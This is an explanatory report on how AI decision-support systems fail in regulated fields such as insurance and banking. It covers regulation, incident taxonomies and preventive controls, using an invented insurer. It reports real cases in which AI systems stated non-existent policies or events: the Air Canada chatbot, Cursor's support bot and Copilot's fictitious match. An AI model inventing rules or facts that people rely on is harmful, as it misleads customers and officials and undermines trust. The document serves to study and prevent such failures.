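# Failures of AI decision support in regulated settings and the controls built against them

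## What AI decision support is and what regulation asks of it

AI decision support is software that drafts, scores, ranks or routes cases for which a person or organisation is accountable. Insurers use it on claims and treatment requests, lenders on credit applications, hospitals on referrals, and public agencies on benefits. A wrong decision can deprive someone of money or care. The law therefore requires organisations to give reasons, treat people equally, keep a human accountable and hold records. In many fields, a public body called a supervisor inspects how they do this. For a long time, this software consisted of scoring formulas and hand-written rules. Large language models, which are programs trained on text that write fluent prose in reply to a question, can now also write the decision letter, including its reasons.

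### The parts of a system and what passes between them

The example throughout is an invented health insurer. Each day it receives 1,200 requests from doctors asking whether a patient's policy covers a treatment before they give it. A language model drafts each decision and cites the policy. Ten reviewers sign off the decisions, 120 a day each. The insurer also uses a separate score to choose patients for a care programme, in which nurses telephone people with long-term illnesses and help them manage their conditions.

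For example, an insurer receives a request for twelve sessions of physiotherapy after a knee operation. The request arrives as case data, which consists of the doctor's letter, the diagnosis codes, the patient's plan, the dates of cover and earlier claims. In a step called retrieval, a search program uses this data to fetch passages from the document store, where the insurer keeps its policy booklets and medical guidelines. The insurer then sends the passages and the case data to a hosted model, which it does not own and which runs on another company's computers. The model returns a draft with a proposed outcome, a paragraph of reasons and a citation.

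The next step is the rule checks, which are ordinary program code that tests a case or a draft against written rules and gives the same result every time. They can test whether the cover was in force on the day, whether the cited clause exists, and whether the patient has used up this year's sessions. The language model is less consistent and can return different drafts for two nearly identical requests. A reviewer sees the draft, the passages and the check results, and approves, changes or rejects the draft. The letter goes out only after the reviewer signs off, and it is the issued decision, which the patient can appeal. Every step should be logged: the data used, the passages fetched, the model version, the draft, the check results, the reviewer's name and action, and the letter as sent.

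The score is separate from this chain. A statistical model calculates it from each patient's claims history, and the care programme calls patients who score above a cut-off. A patient below the cut-off receives no call or letter, so there is nothing for a reviewer to sign or for the patient to appeal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the parts of the insurer's system fit these categories fairly well. The score is a prediction, the draft is a recommendation, the reviewer's approval is the decision, and the letter is its execution. A design can unintentionally blur these steps. For example, if reviewers approve every draft without reading it, the recommendation effectively becomes the decision.

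### Support, automation and who answers

The boundary between support and full automation therefore depends on what the human can do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, distinguished two arrangements in a November 2026 framework for its examiners. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC adds that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, and that pressing a button to give nominal approval may not count as oversight. The insurer's treatment decisions have a human in the loop, at least formally, but its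 care-programme score is fully automated for everyone it does not select.

One organisation, the provider, supplies the model or the AI system, and another, the deployer, uses it on its own cases and answers for the decisions. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes European Commission guidelines of November 2026 that identify the deployer as whoever takes "responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how it is used. A deployer does not need technical control of the system, so the insurer is a deployer even though it cannot inspect the model it rents.

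Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* summarises the Act's definition of a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that builds its own drafting system around a rented model comes close to that definition, so it may be a provider as well as a deployer. The Act puts different duties on the two roles, so anyone planning such a build should settle which roles they hold before signing contracts.

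### Four demands and their legal sources

The wording varies by country and trade, but four demands recur. The table gives one legal source for each.

| Demand | One legal source | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | US Department of Labor claims-procedure rule: a refusal must state the specific reasons and the plan provisions behind it | Employer benefit plans, including health plans |
| Equal treatment | Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act: no discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability | Health programmes that receive federal money |
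| Human responsibility | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation: with some exceptions, a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law |
| Records | US Regulation B: lenders must keep a consumer's application and the information used to judge it for 25 months | Lenders |

All four are binding law, and they apply to the decision regardless of the tool used to make it. A health plan that refuses physiotherapy must give the patient the reason and the clause it relied on, whether the first draft came from a clerk, a formula or a language model. The AI Act will add logging and human oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

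Supervisory guidance sets out what a supervisor regards as sound practice, and an organisation does not break a rule merely by departing from it. Most of what public bodies have written specifically about AI in banking is supervisory guidance.

### The American texts: guidance with a gap in it

None of the banking guidance is addressed to insurers, which in the United States are regulated mainly by the states. It is still useful to insurers because it covers the same kinds of software.

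On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing the risk of relying on models, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Deterministic rule-based software without such a theory is not a model under this definition. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

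If the insurer were a large bank, its care-programme score would count as a model under the guidance, but its rule checks would not. The language model that drafts 1,200 decisions a day would be out of scope, so the guidance would help least with the part of the system that writes to customers. The bank would still have to choose controls for it, and the same footnote refers the bank to its own risk management and governance practices.

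Even where the guidance applies, the agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, would come in "the near future". FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has since asked, separately, for comments on its IT examinations.

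The OCC went further on its own on 4 November 2026, when it issued Bulletin 2026-54, the examiners' framework mentioned above, titled "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework". "Super intelligence" is the term that federal agencies, following an executive order, now use for artificial intelligence. The framework deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 left out. Under its principle of proportionality, controls should grow with the consequences of a failure, however simple or sophisticated the technology. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), an illustrative four-tier scale puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. By analogy, the insurer's drafting system would probably fall in the second tier, and would move up if the insurer removed its reviewers.

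This framework creates no enforceable standard either. The OCC does not even expect banks to measure themselves against it (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026). Banks should still expect questions drawn from it, because examiners may refer to it when they look at a bank's systems (Jones Day, *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026).

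### The European text: binding law with later dates

The AI Act of 2024 is a binding EU regulation. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as judging creditworthiness. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance in its summary of the list.

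Decisions on treatment requests are not named there, so a private insurer's drafting system may well fall outside the high-risk class. Much the same software could fall inside it if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for healthcare, because Annex III has a separate entry for essential public benefits and services. The care-programme score is harder to classify because it estimates something about a person's health, but not in order to set a price. A lawyer would want to review it before anyone called it low-risk.

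The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. These dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of technical standards, so planning on a further delay would be unwise.

Under a transitional rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A deployer relying on this rule has to know when its system changed and by how much.

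Some duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Under Article 4, as amended by the Omnibus, providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee that any one person reaches a given level. At the insurer, those staff would include the ten reviewers.

### Why a gap in guidance leaves the duties standing

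The exclusion of generative AI from SR 26-2 does not give banks a free pass from supervision. In another footnote, the agencies reserve the option of supervisory action for violations of law, and for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC said more bluntly in November that AI "does not change the bank's underlying legal obligations", as quoted by Legal 500.

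The same reasoning applies outside banking. Guidance on models describes ways to meet duties imposed by a statute or a contract with the customer, so excluding one technology from the guidance removes some advice but none of the duties. If the policy covers twelve sessions and the letter refuses them, the insurer has failed to give the patient what the policy promises, even if no supervisor has issued guidance on language models. US bank supervisors seem to follow this reasoning in practice. Unnamed sources told Reuters in June 2026 that the supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including consumer protection law, instead of writing new rules for AI, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

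Without agreement on what counts as adequate testing of a language model, a deployer can put a lot of work into testing and still not know whether an examiner or a court will find it sufficient. The deployer therefore has to build its own case that its controls are good enough, and keep the evidence.

### Five failures

Five kinds of failure put the four demands at risk.

An *invented policy* is a rule, right, deadline or exception that the system presents as the organisation's own but that appears in no rule in force. The insurer's model might refuse the physiotherapy because the request came more than fourteen days after surgery, even though the policy sets no such limit. The OCC's framework specifically mentions hallucinations (fluent but unsupported statements by a model) about fees, rates, account status and policies.

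A *silent update* changes a system's behaviour without anyone disclosing the change and tying it to a named version and date. It can come from the provider or from a change in the deployer's own instructions to the model. Steptoe notes the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough for systems that change in this way.

A *biased referral* occurs when a system sends people in one group to a specialist, a support programme or an investigation at a different rate from people in another group whose cases are alike in the ways that should matter.

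*Overloaded sign-off* means reviewers have more cases than they can properly check in the time available, so their approval stops being a safeguard.

A *log gap* is a record that is missing, incomplete or unlinked, so that nobody can reconstruct a decision. The OCC's examiners will also consider such gaps. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the framework's considerations.

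A single bad letter can involve several of these. For example, the provider changes the model overnight, and the new version starts citing a fourteen-day limit. A reviewer with 120 cases to clear approves the letter. When the patient appeals, the log does not show which version wrote the draft.

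## Classifying a failure and choosing the kind of control

A patient appeals against the letter that refused her physiotherapy under the invented fourteen-day limit. The insurer does not yet know the cause of the error, which determines whether it needs a better rule check, a different arrangement with the provider or more reviewers.

Recording a failure as "model error" on an incident form is nearly useless, because quite different faults produce the same output. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists three that all look like a wrong answer from the model: a fabricated source that nothing verifies, a search over an out-of-date document store, and an unannounced update by the provider. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent repeatedly calls an outside service and fails. If the agent is ignoring the error messages, the remedy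 is a limit on retries. If the service has changed its interface, the agent's request was valid and somebody needs to track the interface versions.

It therefore helps to list symptoms and causes separately. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) does this for failures that users report in open-source language models, with 33 kinds of symptom and 27 kinds of root cause.

### Rebuilding the sequence of events

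The insurer first lists everything that happened to the request in chronological order. Beside each event, it notes what could have stopped the letter at that point.

| Time | Event | What could have stopped the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 23:00 | The provider changes the model behind the name that the insurer's software calls | A test of the new version before it drafts live cases |
| Tuesday, 10:02 | The search program fetches the current physiotherapy clause, and the model drafts a refusal that cites it and adds a fourteen-day limit | A stricter instruction to the model, perhaps |
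| Tuesday, 10:03 | The rule checks confirm that the cited clause exists and pass the draft | A check that compares every deadline in a draft with the deadlines in the policy |
| Tuesday, 14:40 | A reviewer approves the draft | Enough time to open the clause and read it |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The letter goes out, and the log keeps the draft without the model version | Nothing by now, though a complete record would have helped later |
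| Three weeks later | The patient appeals | |

The update came before the letter, but it may not have caused the error, because the old version might have written the same thing. Two comparisons narrow down the cause. The insurer first searches the retrieved passages for the fourteen-day limit. If an old booklet contained the limit, the document store would be at fault and the model would have copied it accurately. The search finds no passage that contains it.

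Next, the insurer sends the same request and passages to both versions of the model, twenty times each because the drafts vary from run to run. If the limit appears in six drafts from the new version and none from the old one, that suggests the update caused the error. If it appears about equally often in both, the weakness existed before Monday, and the insurer also has to look for wrong letters from before then. The insurer can make this comparison only if the provider still offers the old version. If the log doesn't record the model version, the insurer also has to infer from the date which version wrote the draft.

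The insurer can now fill in four fields. The *primary cause* is the first point at which a safeguard should have acted, here the change that went live without a test. The *contributing causes* are the missing check on deadlines, the reviewer's lack of time and the log without a version. The third field is when the failure *could first be seen*. Refusals citing a deadline began to appear on Tuesday morning, although nobody noticed for three weeks. The fourth is whether the effect *can be undone*. The insurer can reverse the refusal and pay for the sessions, but it cannot undo the three weeks the patient went without treatment after a knee operation.

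*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice under the AI Act. Under that draft, providers who sign the code would have to report both the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis. The insurer needs the same two things, although the draft was not written for deployers.

### What the published schemes classify

Researchers have published several sets of categories that an insurer can use instead of inventing its own. The sets classify different things, so their categories are not interchangeable.

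In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) classified the ways AI products fail to work. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, drawing on a repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They tagged the cases repeatedly and merged the tags into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures, such as overstated claims.

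The taxonomy by Raji and colleagues predates language models that draft decision letters and is mostly of historical interest here, but two of its categories are still useful. "Impossible tasks" covers systems that could not work however carefully they were built, for example because no available data measure the thing to be predicted. No downstream check can fix such a system. "Missing safety features" includes the lack of a working appeal. In Idaho, an algorithm set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with disabilities, and the officials who heard appeals believed they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results. The taxonomy is less useful for the insurer's reviewers, because it deliberately leaves out infrastructural and environmental failures around the technology, and reviewer overload may well be one of those.

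In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) classify failures more narrowly, at a single workflow step where an approval or payment commits the organisation. They derived their eight failure modes from what such a step needs rather than from a collection of incidents. The step needs inputs, a supported assessment, authority, a decision that is still valid, a definite rule, a truthful record and a path that nobody can bypass. The table gives the codes for the failure modes, with examples from the invented health insurer.

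| Mode | What is wrong | Example at the health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Unauthorised commitment | The approver lacks standing for this case | A junior reviewer approves a treatment above their limit |
| F2 Stale-decision execution | The approval was valid, but the case changed before it took effect | The patient's cover ends between the approval and the letter |
| F3 Incomplete-evidence discharge | The step goes ahead before the required facts arrive | A refusal goes out before the surgeon's report comes in |
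| F4 Ungrounded discharge | The conclusion does not follow from what is on file | The refusal relies on a limit that the policy does not contain |
| F5 Prohibited commitment | Nobody may make this commitment | Staff promise cover of a kind the insurer has no licence to sell |
| F6 Inconsistent-rule adjudication | It is unclear which version of the rules applies | The operation was in December, the request came in January, and the two years' booklets differ |
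| F7 Narrative capture | A summary has replaced the facts | The file keeps the model's summary and drops the doctor's letter |
| F8 Governance bypass | The action takes place outside the controlled path | Someone changes a decision directly in the database |

The paper's example shows how several failure modes can occur in one file. Submission 8871 is an application for commercial property insurance worth $8.2 million. A program extracts three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines from the documents. The agent sums them up as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, which is F4 because there are three. A junior underwriter approves it, which is F1 because that much exposure needs a senior colleague's approval. The senior colleague then reads all three exceptions and validly approves the application. Before the policy takes effect, an inspector reports a fourth exception,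 so acting on the senior approval would be F2. Only a fresh check just before the policy is issued would catch this failure.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) sorts failures by the layer of control that should have caught them. The control layer covers a single agent and its guardrails, the adaptive-systems layer covers agents that affect one another, the supervisory layer covers the people who oversee them, and the engineering-operations layer covers releases, monitoring and rollback. The paper classifies 62 incidents, 35 from the public AI Incident Database and most of the others from vendors' and researchers' own accounts. It assigns 52 primarily to the control layer, seven to adaptive systems, two to supervision and one to operations. In 51 of the 62, at least one other layer contributed. Among the 52 control-layer incidents, 43 also involved operations and 36 involved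 supervision.

Bajaj classifies failures by the part of the system that failed, so that each one goes to the team that can fix it. The six classes are model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Bajaj attributes this failure to the lack of a check comparing the chatbot's claims with the policy, and treats the model's capacity to make things up as a known property to design around.

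The scheme also classifies how a failure comes to light. "Immediate" failures trigger an alert within minutes, "delayed" ones take hours or days to surface, and "silent" ones surface weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of the 36 incidents Bajaj took from public records, 19 were silent. Another 14 incidents in the dataset are composites that Bajaj constructed to fill out the classes, and the operations class contains only composites.

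### The same letter under two schemes

Telukunta and colleagues give the primary code to the earliest layer whose correct functioning would have interrupted the failure. "Earliest" refers to the order of their layers, which begins with the single agent, and has nothing to do with the clock. A check on deadlines would have stopped the physiotherapy letter. Its primary code is therefore the control layer, even though the untested update happened eleven hours before. The reviewer brings in supervision as a secondary code, and the untested update brings in operations. (Strictly, the letter might not qualify for their collection at all, because they exclude failures of a single model answer and the insurer's model only drafts.)

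The letter could fall into either of two classes in Bajaj's scheme. One is model drift, whose first sub-class is an unannounced update by the provider. The other is safety and compliance failure, because the letter wrongly refuses treatment based on a rule that does not exist. Bajaj and a second coder faced the same ambiguity in two incidents involving invented legal advice or citations, and they classified both by their consequence. By that precedent, the letter belongs under safety and compliance.

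The insurer's problem is a control failure under one scheme and either drift or a compliance failure under the other. The choice matters because the label tends to determine who is assigned the work. If the insurer records only drift, it will pin the model to a fixed version, but the old version may still occasionally invent a limit. If it records only a control failure, it will add the deadline check, which won't fix anything else the update changed, such as how readily the model proposes refusals. The insurer needs both fixes, and it will recognize this only if it records the contributing causes alongside the primary one.

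*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) uses a rule that would classify the letter differently again. When two causes fit, labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. For the letter, that would be "fabrication", one of the paper's eleven root causes, and the classification would not record the update.

None of these rules is the correct one, but the choice among them affects the totals. Telukunta and colleagues expected a material share of primary codes to fall in the adaptive-systems and supervisory layers, but only nine of 62 did. They attribute this to their rule, which assigns an incident to the control layer whenever a well-designed agent could also have caught it. An insurer's rule will similarly skew its year-end count of primary causes, so the insurer should write the rule down before it starts and apply it to every case.

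### How far the people and models doing the coding agree

If two competent people put the same letter into different classes, the yearly totals depend on who happened to do the coding. Researchers test for this by having two coders work independently and calculating Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

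CASE shows why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. Its coders were language models that extracted features from each report, and fixed rules then used those features to assign a layer. In the first check, Telukunta and colleagues gave one model two differently worded versions of the instructions. The results differed on 16 of 363 candidate incidents, so raw agreement was 96%. Kappa was 0.83, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Chance agreement is that high because most candidates did not qualify for the study, and two coders who each reject most candidates will often agree even if they choose at random.

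The researchers acknowledge that two versions of a prompt to one model are hardly independent, and they call 0.83 a measure of how robust the protocol is. When they gave the original instructions to a model from another provider, its classifications differed on 32 candidates and kappa fell to 0.643. Most of the differences were about whether an incident involved an autonomous agent, and few were about the layer.

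The two models agreed much less on the secondary codes. For each incident, their overlap is the number of further layers that both models named divided by the number that either named. If one model names supervision and operations and the other names only operations, the overlap is 0.5. The average was 0.173. The incident study's main result, that 51 of 62 incidents involve more than one layer, therefore depends on its least reliable codes, as they stood after the first author settled the disagreements. It is plausible that most failures have several causes, but the exact proportion is less trustworthy.

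Other studies suggest that piloting the categories and keeping them few improves agreement between coders. Li and colleagues had a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases, and 0.61 to 0.79 in later checks between human coders. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reported 0.89 on 31 relabelled incidents, with only four root causes and a rulebook that the team had revised after a pilot. Those incidents were outages and similar faults in one kind of service, which are probably easier to classify than wrong decisions.

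Bajaj reports perfect agreement (1.00) between coders, but on only 20 incidents. With a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as one in seven at the 95% confidence level. The paper discloses that the second coder also wrote a related study that Bajaj cites.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, shows a good way to report weak agreement. It measured agreement with a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Its codes for failure modes fell below the conventional threshold of 0.80, so it treats every finding that depends on them as provisional. The insurer could do the same with its own categories. Two people would code the same thirty wrong letters separately, then add a boundary rule with an example wherever they disagreed.

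### What a collection of incidents cannot show

Even perfect coding would not reveal how often failures occur, because nobody knows how many decisions the same systems got right. The recorded incidents are also not a fair sample of failures. Public databases contain what journalists covered or what someone chose to submit, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that they may reflect the biases of submitters and reviewers. Telukunta and colleagues expect their own sources to overrepresent spectacular failures and miss quiet ones, including oversight that failed without anyone noticing. Their 95% interval of 73% to 91% for the control layer's share accounts for the small number of incidents, but not for bias in which incidents became known.

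The source of failure records can greatly affect which kinds of failure appear in them. Li and colleagues compared 397 failure records from the research literature with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The literature emphasised planning and reasoning, while the GitHub records were mostly about execution, tools and infrastructure. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each source makes visible and do not claim that it reflects how common the failures are. Bajaj's count of 19 silent incidents out of 36 needs the same caution, because failures that nobody has noticed yet are not in any dataset.

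A collection of incidents also cannot show that a control would have worked. CASE's primary code assumes this, because it assigns an incident to the control layer if a correctly designed agent would have prevented it. Nobody reran the 62 incidents with the control in place, and there is no comparison group of cases in which the control was present and the failure still happened. Bhadane and colleagues ran their controls, but on 42 scripted cases that they had written themselves, along with the rules. They say the results show how the specification behaves, not how well it would do in production.

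*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records how an event came to light separately from whether it actually harmed anyone, two things that are often confused. This keeps a researcher's demonstration from being counted as harm while still recording near misses. The insurer should do the same, because a wrong draft that a reviewer catches is evidence about both the model and the reviewer.

The insurer can estimate how often a failure occurs by sampling its own 1,200 decisions a day, whereas none of the published collections can provide such an estimate. Suppose it draws 200 sent letters at random and finds invented deadlines in two. Its best estimate is 1%, or twelve letters a day, but because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from one or two letters a day to about forty.

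### Preventing, detecting and repairing

A *preventive* control, such as a rule check that blocks a draft, acts before a decision takes effect. A *detective* control reveals a failure that has already happened. A *repair* reverses or compensates for the failure's effect. If a wrong letter was sent, repair includes finding the other people who received the same one.

The choice between them depends mostly on the last two fields of the incident record. If the insurer can fully undo an effect and would notice it quickly, detection and repair may be enough. The harder an effect is to undo, the more the insurer should spend on prevention. Bhadane and colleagues apply this principle in their set of responses. When there is doubt whether the file supports an assessment, a reversible action may go ahead under monitoring, but an irreversible one goes to a human reviewer. They also keep repair separate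 from the other responses because they don't regard undoing an effect as a stronger way of refusing an action. For example, a stale approval calls for a pause if the payment hasn't been made and for recovery if it has.

The same tool can serve different purposes depending on when it runs. A deadline check is preventive when run on each draft and detective when run on last month's letters. The insurer can run its regression set, a fixed collection of test cases with known right outcomes, before it accepts a new model version. It can also run the set every night against a hosted model that might have changed without notice. A log prevents very little by itself, but without one the insurer would have to guess what to repair.

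Preventive controls add work, much of it for reviewers. In the scripted replay, the controller that rechecked earlier approvals sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, while a version that did not recheck them sent five. The rechecking controller also stopped far more bad actions. But at an insurer whose reviewers already have 120 cases a day, a preventive control could catch one failure and worsen another by adding to their workload.

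An insurer that relies mainly on complaints to detect failures will miss some of them. A patient who receives a letter wrongly refusing treatment has a reason to appeal, but patients rarely complain when the insurer approves their treatment by mistake or when their score keeps them out of the care programme. To find these cases, the insurer has to sample decisions at random and compare groups. Preventive checks on the controlled path cannot stop an action taken outside it (F8 in the earlier table), but the insurer can detect the action afterwards by comparing the letters it posted with the approvals in its log.

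The table applies these distinctions to the five failures, with the main control for each and the kind of work it does.

| Failure | Where it starts | First visible sign | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | The model states a rule that no passage in force contains | A reason or deadline in a draft with no matching clause | Prevents: a check of every stated rule against the current policy |
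| Silent update | The provider or the insurer changes the model, its instructions or its settings without a recorded version | A shift in refusal rates, reasons or wording on unchanged test cases | Prevents: a fixed snapshot, replaced only after a regression test. Detects: the same test run every night |
| Biased referral | The score's target, data or cut-off suits one group's cases better than another's | Different referral rates for groups with similar needs | Detects: a regular comparison between groups. Repairs: a corrected score and a second look at the people it passed over |
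| Overloaded sign-off | More drafts arrive than the reviewers can properly read | Very short review times and hardly any rejected drafts | Prevents: a limit on cases per reviewer. Detects: known wrong drafts placed in the queue |
| Log gap | A step writes no record, or writes one that nobody can link to the case | A missing version, passage or name when someone tries to rebuild a decision | Prevents: a block on sending any letter whose record is incomplete |

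## Preventing the system from stating rules that do not exist

The model added the fourteen-day limit to the physiotherapy letter even though the search program had fetched the right clause. Other invented rules start earlier in the process, with a failed search or an old booklet, and a control that stops one kind can miss another.

### Where an invented rule comes from

Suppose a doctor asks for a new kind of knee brace that the insurer's booklets never mention. The search program still returns its closest matches, perhaps the clauses on crutches and wheelchairs, because it ranks passages by similarity and does not check whether any of them answers the question. The insurer has instructed the model to give reasons, so it writes them even though no clause covers the brace.

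The search can also return the wrong passage. Last year's booklet may allow ten physiotherapy sessions and this year's twelve, in wording so similar that the search can't reliably pick the newer edition. If it returns the older one, the draft states a limit that applied only until December.

Even when it is given the correct passages, the model can merge two rules, for instance by applying the home-nursing clause's requirement of a hospital stay to physiotherapy. It can also leave out an exception. If the clause allows twelve sessions a year but twenty in the year after joint surgery, the model may draft a refusal of the thirteenth session for someone who has just had a knee replaced.

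The fourteen-day limit arose in a fifth way. The clause set no deadline, and the model filled the gap with the kind of time limit common in other insurance documents. Its training text presumably contained many such limits.

Comparing the draft with the retrieved passages would catch the fourteen-day limit but not the rule from last year's booklet, because the retrieved passage contains that rule too. The insurer therefore has to control what is in the document store before it checks what the model writes.

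### Air Canada, Cursor and an invented football match

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied on 17 November and was refused.

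In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website", whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed too. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

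The Air Canada decision does not establish that a language model made anything up, although people often cite the case as an example of that. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and an outdated scripted reply could have produced the same screenshot. The type of chatbot did not affect the airline's liability, but it matters for choosing a control, because a scripted reply mainly needs an owner and a review date.

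In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program that helps people write software, found that switching devices logged them out. According to eWeek, a support email from "Sam" described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI bot, and the company had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of cancelled subscriptions and a public apology from co-founder Michael Truell. A timing fault on slow connections apparently caused the logouts, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

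The users had asked why something was happening, and the company did not yet know, so no document could have contained the answer. Even with a perfect document store, the bot would have needed a way to hand the question to a person.

The AI error at West Midlands Police in England involved an invented event rather than an invented rule. The force's advice on banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match in Birmingham referred to an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that the chief constable told MPs the fictitious match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. He had previously denied that the force used AI and blamed a Google search, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The police watchdog found eight inaccuracies, including the fictitious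 match, so Copilot does not account for all the problems with the advice.

The police case involved invented evidence rather than invented policy, because the false statement was about a past event. A rule store would not have helped the police, who needed to look up the fixture. At the insurer, a draft that mentions a surgeon's report nobody sent has the same fault, and a program can catch it by comparing the draft with the case file.

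### A rule store with owners and dates

The insurer can control which rules the model receives by dividing its booklets into separate rules and keeping a record for each. The record for the physiotherapy rule might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | PHY-4, version 3 |
| Text | Up to twelve sessions in a calendar year |
| Exceptions | PHY-4a: up to twenty in the twelve months after joint surgery |
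| Plans | Standard and Plus |
| In force | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Date that counts | Date of treatment |
| Owner | Head of outpatient benefits |

The "date that counts" determines which booklet applies when a case spans two, such as a December operation followed by a January request. Depending on the policy, it may be the date of the operation, the request or the treatment, so someone has to check the contract and record which one applies. Otherwise the search program or the model will in effect select the date, perhaps inconsistently.

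Because of the exceptions field, any person or model that retrieves PHY-4 also receives PHY-4a. The owner approves changes to the wording and answers questions that the store does not cover. The website, booklets and letters should all take their text from this record. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the bereavement page on the same website, which is less likely when both use the same source text.

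*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) extends the idea from single rules to whole kinds of decision. A "policy skill" is a versioned package that specifies, among other things, which passages the system may search, what evidence it needs, which answers it may give, when a person must review the case and what happens if evidence is missing. When a policy changes, the organisation issues a new version of the skill, and earlier decisions stay linked to the old one.

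A rule store takes work to maintain and creates errors of its own. A mistyped end date can remove a valid rule from every search, and the model will then start making up rules to replace it.

### Retrieval limited to rules in force

When the store includes the dates each rule was in force, the search program can first remove every rule that belongs to another plan or was not in force on the relevant date, then look for the closest matches among the rest. Without this filter, a superseded clause can rank first because its wording resembles the doctor's letter.

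*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system for handling money-laundering alerts, which a bank's monitoring software raises in large numbers for investigators to dismiss, monitor or escalate. The system first filters by customer, date, product and access rights, then ranks what remains by meaning. It gives priority to the most recent policy documents in force and leaves out superseded ones where possible.

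The insurer needs something stricter than a preference for recent documents, because the latest version may be the wrong one for the December operation and is usually the wrong one for an appeal against last year's refusal.

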